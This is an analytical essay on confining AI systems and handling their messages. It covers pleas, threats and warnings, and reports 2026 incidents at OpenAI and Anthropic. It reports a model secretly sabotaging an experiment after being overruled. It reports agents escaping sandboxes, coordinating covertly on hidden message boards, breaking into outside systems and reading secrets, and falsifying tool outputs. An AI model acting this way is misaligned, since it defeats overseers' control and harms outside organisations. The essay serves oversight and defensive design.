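Other products cannot be usefully tested. A small trial of a plan to reorganise the world economy could not give anyone confidence in the rest of it. An AI's assurance that it is friendly has the same problem. In *AI box*, an online game in which the player acting as the AI has one message to avoid destruction, a gatekeeper refused to accept any proof of friendliness because the rules let nobody inspect the AI's code. Real operators can inspect a model, but they do not yet know how to confirm such a proof. If they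 cannot check a product, they should not act on it in any way that would be hard to reverse, however valuable it would be if genuine.

### Pleas and responses short of release

A plea differs from a threat because ignoring a plea may do harm. Suppose the operators think there is a 1 per cent chance that a plea describes real suffering, and consider a week of such suffering as bad as one human death. The expected harm of ignoring one AI for a week is then 0.01 deaths. If releasing it had a one in a million chance of killing a million people, the expected harm of release would be one death, a hundred times as much.

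If the organisation is running 1,000 copies, the expected suffering rises to the equivalent of ten deaths, which is ten times the expected harm of release. Pausing all the copies would end the suffering as surely as release, assuming that a paused AI feels nothing, and would create no new risk of escape. Someone who compared only release and continued confinement could miss this option and conclude that compassion requires letting the AI out. Because operators can pause the copies, they can take a plea seriously without deciding how likely the suffering is to be real.

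Four responses short of release have different costs:

- Pausing the AI stops whatever is happening to it but also stops the work. An AI that wants to avoid a test could use pleas to delay it, so staff might pause once for each new complaint and resume after somebody has reviewed it.
- Preserving the weights costs little, though the organisation then has to protect the stored copy from theft.
- Changing the conditions might mean ending an abusive conversation or letting the AI abandon a task it keeps failing. It also teaches the AI which complaints get results, unless a reset follows.
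- Outside review brings in people with less interest in carrying on, but it also exposes more people to the AI's messages.

A plea for release does not have to lead to any of these. If the AI describes a particular problem, staff can deal with it and truthfully explain that release is not available.

Cutting off objections may carry its own risks. In one of Lynch and colleagues' fictional scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had twice objected, on grounds of AI welfare, to an experiment it was helping to run. The project lead had restricted its right to post and told it the decision was final. In 11 of 20 runs the model secretly undermined the experiment, and in another eight it interfered but told the team. Eleven other models secretly interfered in only 1 of 220 runs in total.

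The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, and Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The restriction was also part of the fixed scenario, so nobody knows whether the model would have behaved better with its posting rights intact. Still, the case gives operators a reason to watch an AI more closely after they overrule it, because it may stop complaining without having accepted the decision.

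### When a warning is worth checking

Staff cannot investigate every alarming message from an AI that can write thousands of them. A check is worth its cost if

*b* × *d* × *L* > *K*,

where *b* is the share of such warnings that are true (the base rate), *d* is the chance that the check detects a real fault, *L* is the loss that detection would prevent, and *K* is the cost of the check.

Suppose that 2 per cent of a confined AI's warnings about its equipment are true. An undetected fault costs £500,000, and an engineer who has not read the AI's argument can find 90 per cent of real faults for £4,000 per warning. The average saving is

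0.02 × 0.9 × £500,000 = £9,000,

so the check is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile if fewer than about 0.9 per cent of warnings are true. The 2 per cent is only an assumption, and an organisation would have to estimate its own rate by keeping a log of past warnings and checking some of them at random.

A warning can be false even after the engineer confirms it. Suppose the engineer also reports a fault in 5 per cent of cases where there is none. Out of 1,000 warnings, 20 are true and the engineer confirms 18 of them, but also confirms 49 of the 980 false ones, so only 27 per cent of the confirmed warnings are true. If a second engineer with the same accuracy independently checks the confirmed warnings, about 87 per cent of those that both confirm are true. One confirmation may be enough to justify a pause, but an expensive repair should wait for the second.

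The AI can manipulate this calculation if the operators take *L* from its message. By claiming a loss of £500 billion, it could make a check look worthwhile at almost any base rate. Engineers should estimate the loss without relying on the AI's description. The organisation also needs a budget for checks, since 100 warnings a week would cost £400,000 to investigate. Choosing at random which warnings to check would stop the AI from using up the budget on false warnings just before a true one.

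Operators should keep checking an AI's warnings even if its earlier ones were accurate, because an AI could send accurate warnings about small faults to gain trust for a false one about something important. The subject of a warning also doesn't show whether it is true. At one point in the *AI box* game, the only AI that nobody had chosen to destroy was one that had warned of a dangerous AI at Google. The players seem to have spared it because the warning matched something they already worried about, although they could not check it.

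### A response for each kind of message

Many messages combine several kinds of content. An AI might write that the cooling system will fail tonight unless the AI gets control of the fans. Staff can send the warning to an engineer and put the request for access through the usual delay. If any part of a message is a threat, staff should also follow the rules for threats.

The following table combines ideas from the sources discussed so far, and no single source proposes all of it. "Readers" are staff who cannot widen the AI's access.

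| Message | Who sees it | What reply they may give | What action may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question | Readers, or only a program if it can check the answer | A follow-up question within the agreed limits | Use of the answer after a check that suits the possible harm |
| Request for wider access | Readers; decision-makers see only a short form | A scripted reply with a date for the decision | Refusal, another way to fix the problem, or wider access after a delay and two approvals |
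| Threat | Readers and security staff; any person it targets steps aside | None, or a refusal written in advance | A pause, a check of the AI's channels and protection of the target, but no concession |
| Offer | Readers; specialists see the product without the argument for it | A request to deliver the product first | Independent tests, then any agreed reward other than access |
| Plea | Readers and a welfare panel | A truthful acknowledgement and a date for an answer | A pause, preserved weights, changed conditions or outside review |
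| Warning | Readers; an engineer sees only the factual claim | A scripted acknowledgement | An independent check and precautions that staff can reverse |
| Any message by an unapproved route | The recipient, who forwards it to readers and security staff | None by that route | Closing the route, finding other recipients, then treating the message by its kind |

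## Whether organisations follow their own procedures

Rules about who reads a message and what may follow are useful only if staff apply them even when a deadline is close or a system is not set up as they think. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each described tests that went wrong because people or systems did not do what the company expected. Staff saw warnings and misjudged them, or relied on isolation that did not exist. The accounts contain little sign of an AI persuading a reader to let it bypass controls.

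### Four warnings at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service that supplied them with software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent left the first note on 12 May, asking the others for a missing file. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared information and ways around their restrictions. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while trying to cheat in a test of their hacking ability.

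The agents had not written the notes for people, but staff had several chances to realise what was going on.

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the board's significance |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to a hacking test and its message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
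| 5 July | An outage, and signs that someone had gained administrator access to the shared service | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked a known weakness; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity, at 12:03 UTC | Staff began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC |

The June alert is the most instructive because the monitoring worked and the responders found the right cause, yet the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI does not explain why. The staff may have thought that agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks. An organisation can avoid this mistake by judging the channel an agent uses as well as its behaviour. A hacking test may require an agent to attack its assigned target, but this one did not require agents to exchange messages.

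In July, staff treated the break-in as a software fault. They closed the route and told the vendor about the flaw. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board. They did not work out what the agents had been telling one another or why. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July and set up a new board the same day.

On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the test. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, which can include passwords and keys, from an OpenAI cloud store. The next day, the company connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in.

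OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August, and they differ slightly on whether it should have responded sooner. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they "should have", and that weaknesses in passing on early warnings contributed to the incident.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, reported for The New York Times that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident and were ignored. The employees feared that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the employees gave the warning. It is harder to establish why nobody acted on it. The executives may have ignored it because they were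 under pressure to release a model, or because they thought the risk was small.

The warning was correct on one important point. OpenAI already had software that checked many models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write before they act) for signs of misconduct. It did not run that software on the tests that led to the break-in.

### An alert that nobody turned into a stop

In August, OpenAI announced a stricter rule for its most severe alerts. Staff on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also said it was working on a system that would end a test if nobody responded.

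About a month later, an agent in training got out of a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. According to Hindustan Times, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run, which was expected to stop automatically, kept going. It took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand.

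It is unclear whether OpenAI had classed this alert as one of the most severe. If it had, staff missed the 30-minute limit by at least an hour and a half. The reviewer was fast, so the delay came after a person had seen the alert.

The case suggests a weakness in any system that acts only when nobody answers. If clicking "acknowledge" counts as an answer, a reviewer who clicks and then hesitates has switched off the automatic protection. It would be safer to let the countdown continue until someone stops the run or records a reason for continuing it. Continuing the run could require a second person's approval, while anyone on duty could stop it alone.

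To stop a dangerous test in time, a monitor has to detect the problem, a person has to recognise that it is serious, someone with authority has to hear about it, and the stop has to work. If each step succeeds independently 90 per cent of the time, the whole procedure succeeds with probability

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66,

or about two times in three. Raising detection alone to 99 per cent improves this only to about 72 per cent. Each of these steps failed at OpenAI at some point in 2026. Knowledge of the board did not reach the right leaders after May, on-call staff misjudged the June alert, the reasoning monitors were not running in July, and the automatic stop failed in September.

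An organisation can test the last step without waiting for an incident. If an automatic stop works in 59 drills in a row, the organisation can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 5 per cent of the time. Weekly drills would take more than a year, but software could run one every day and finish in two months. The drills have to use the same kinds of workload as the real runs, since a stop that works on test workloads may not work on training runs.

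### When the organisation misinforms the AI

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped to run the tests.

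The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before the review. The three cases involved only six runs, so a random check of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of those runs. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have checked the internet connection before the tests and watched the logs as they ran.

The company responded quickly once it began the review on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified all three cases the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

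The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, but did not stop for that reason. In two of them it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The software ran on 15 real systems.
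- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and the false instructions support that view. The view is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the target was real. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases without a controlled comparison.

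In a separate test with Irregular, an OpenAI model attacked a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. That environment was also connected to the internet by mistake, and Irregular paused the tests. A laboratory's procedure has to cover its contractors, because its staff may have no direct way of knowing whether a contractor's system is isolated.

Operators can give a confined AI explicit limits instead of relying on descriptions of its isolation. A limit such as "You may act only on the machines in this list" still applies if the isolation fails, whereas "You have no internet access" becomes false if somebody configures the network wrongly. Anthropic thinks clear limits of this kind would probably have kept its models off the internet.

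Operators could also tell the AI what they intend without claiming to be certain. They might write, "We mean this network to be isolated. If you see evidence that it is not, stop and report it." This message stays true even if the network turns out not to be isolated, and it gives the AI a reason to report the evidence instead of explaining it away. However, a model may behave more cautiously if it thinks its targets could be real, so researchers may learn less about its full abilities. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk when testing models before release.

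These cases show that someone has to test the network before putting "no internet access" between honesty tags. The Anthropic incidents are also a reason to narrow Finnveden's exception for misleading statements about security, because a model that believes nothing around it is real has little reason to hold back.

### The warning that no agent sent

No agent sent OpenAI's staff an unsolicited message during the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI would have benefited from one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents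 that had thought of alerting a human to the misconduct, but none that had tried to.

One agent dismissed the idea of reporting because it was not its task. Another considered whether it could notify anyone and concluded that there was no user to tell. Some raised their concerns on the message board itself, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

A reporting channel might have helped, but the agents that thought they had no way to report did not look for one. An organisation probably has to tell its AI that the channel exists and what to report there, and train the AI to use it.

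The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that told staff "I think this task cannot be solved" would have alerted them to a real problem with the test. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

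Staff would need help handling the number of reports. Wijk and colleagues say the experiments launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents were spread evenly over the tasks and each one with an unsolved task reported it, staff would receive about 4,400 messages. Software could group these by task without showing anyone the agents' arguments, leaving staff with 198 cases to investigate.

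### What the companies changed

OpenAI announced most of its reforms in August. The changes that matter most for handling messages and alerts concern who decides:

- Written triggers will define which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
- The company will specify which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.
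- Monitoring of written reasoning is now compulsory for training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.
- Staff will get a way to halt every run of a particular kind across the company.

The last of these addresses a problem that continued well after the break-in. An operator needs a complete list of what is running to be sure that a stop order covers everything. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved by 23 July, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

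The rule about restarting may be just as important. In July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on a large scale two days after finding the compromised service. Before approving a restart, the company could require a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author would have to account for every earlier warning, making it harder to overlook what a team had seen in May. Whoever approves the restart should not be waiting for the test results.

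Even if the new alert system works as planned, it leaves time for damage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging suspicious activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Agents on the main July board posted 1,188 messages in its first three hours, not counting files. At that rate, they could post about 400 messages in the hour before a pause.

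OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company already knew about this incident when it improved the monitors it used in its investigation. A new kind of misconduct would be harder for the monitors to detect. Staff also did not stop the test after the June alert, which came two weeks before the break-in.

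Sources disagree somewhat about how far the records can be trusted. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw agents make to falsify their tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. The two statements may refer to different records. An organisation that relies on a log because it believes the AI cannot alter it should still have somebody test this by trying to alter the log.

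Anthropic said it would expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its contractors more rigorously. It was also discussing an outside review with METR.

OpenAI paused again after the September incident. It stopped training its most capable models with tools until it had fixed the flaw in the sandbox, and said it would never resume training the model involved. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety non-profit, questioned whether the company would find the root cause or quickly patch the problem and carry on.

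Neither OpenAI's August plan nor the changes Anthropic announced in July include a rule for employees who receive a message from a model. OpenAI's plan covers employees who detect misconduct, so it would probably apply to an email from an escaped agent, but it does not specify who may read the email or whether anyone may answer it. The companies may have internal rules about this that outsiders have not seen and cannot assess.

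### Outside reviewers and legal duties

A company that failed to follow its procedures is poorly placed to judge its own failure. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment except free use of its models for the analysis. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded its handling of the incident, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledged that some of their editing decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Their findings on the agents' behaviour are detailed, but almost everything known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI or the press.

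OpenAI has not always disclosed problems promptly. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a public website as another message board. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told The Express Tribune (2026) that he had found 18 more websites that agents had used between May and July. The activity was closer to spam than to hacking, but site owners who did not know about it could hardly protect themselves.

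Members of the US Congress have asked OpenAI for more information. Congressman Casar (2026) told the company that its answers to his questions were insufficient and that it had not released the logs he requested. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company that he was concerned about reports that it had restricted independent auditing.

A legal duty to report incidents would help outsiders, but it cannot replace a duty to have a working procedure, because a company can report only the incidents it has recognised. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. A reporting deadline that ran from the moment OpenAI knew would have started nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident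 METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

A law could instead require a company to name the people who may stop a run, practise stopping one, and keep a record of each warning and the response. Inspectors could check all of this before anything went wrong. They would have to look at drills and records as well as written rules, since OpenAI's August rule did not make the September run stop any sooner.

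### Whether commercial pressure rules out confinement

Some critics consider all this irrelevant, because they expect competition to keep companies from using strict confinement for long. OpenAI's sandbox design gives this argument some support. The company let agents use the shared software service because some of their work needed it, and described its controls as a balance between security and usefulness. The agents used that service as a message board and to reach the internet.

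Tighter confinement is also expensive. OpenAI says its security work after the incident came at significant cost and delayed its most advanced research. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Defenders of confinement reply that companies can confine a model only for short tests before release, when they know least about what it can do. Suppose a company takes 26 weeks to develop a model and spends one of them on dangerous tests. If strict confinement made those tests take three times as long, it would add two weeks, or about 8 per cent. The same slowdown across all 26 weeks would add a year.

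At least one leading company has been willing to accept a two-week delay. OpenAI paused some of its training for that long after the break-in, SiliconANGLE reported. But it was responding to a public incident, and a company may be less willing to accept the same delay for every new model when nothing has gone wrong.

The reply also doesn't cover the period before the tests begin. The agents in the OpenAI incident first learned to use the message board during training, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. A rule that applied only to pre-release tests would have missed both. OpenAI's new monitoring requirement depends on how capable a model is, whether or not the company plans to sell it. A rule for strict confinement could use the same kind of threshold.
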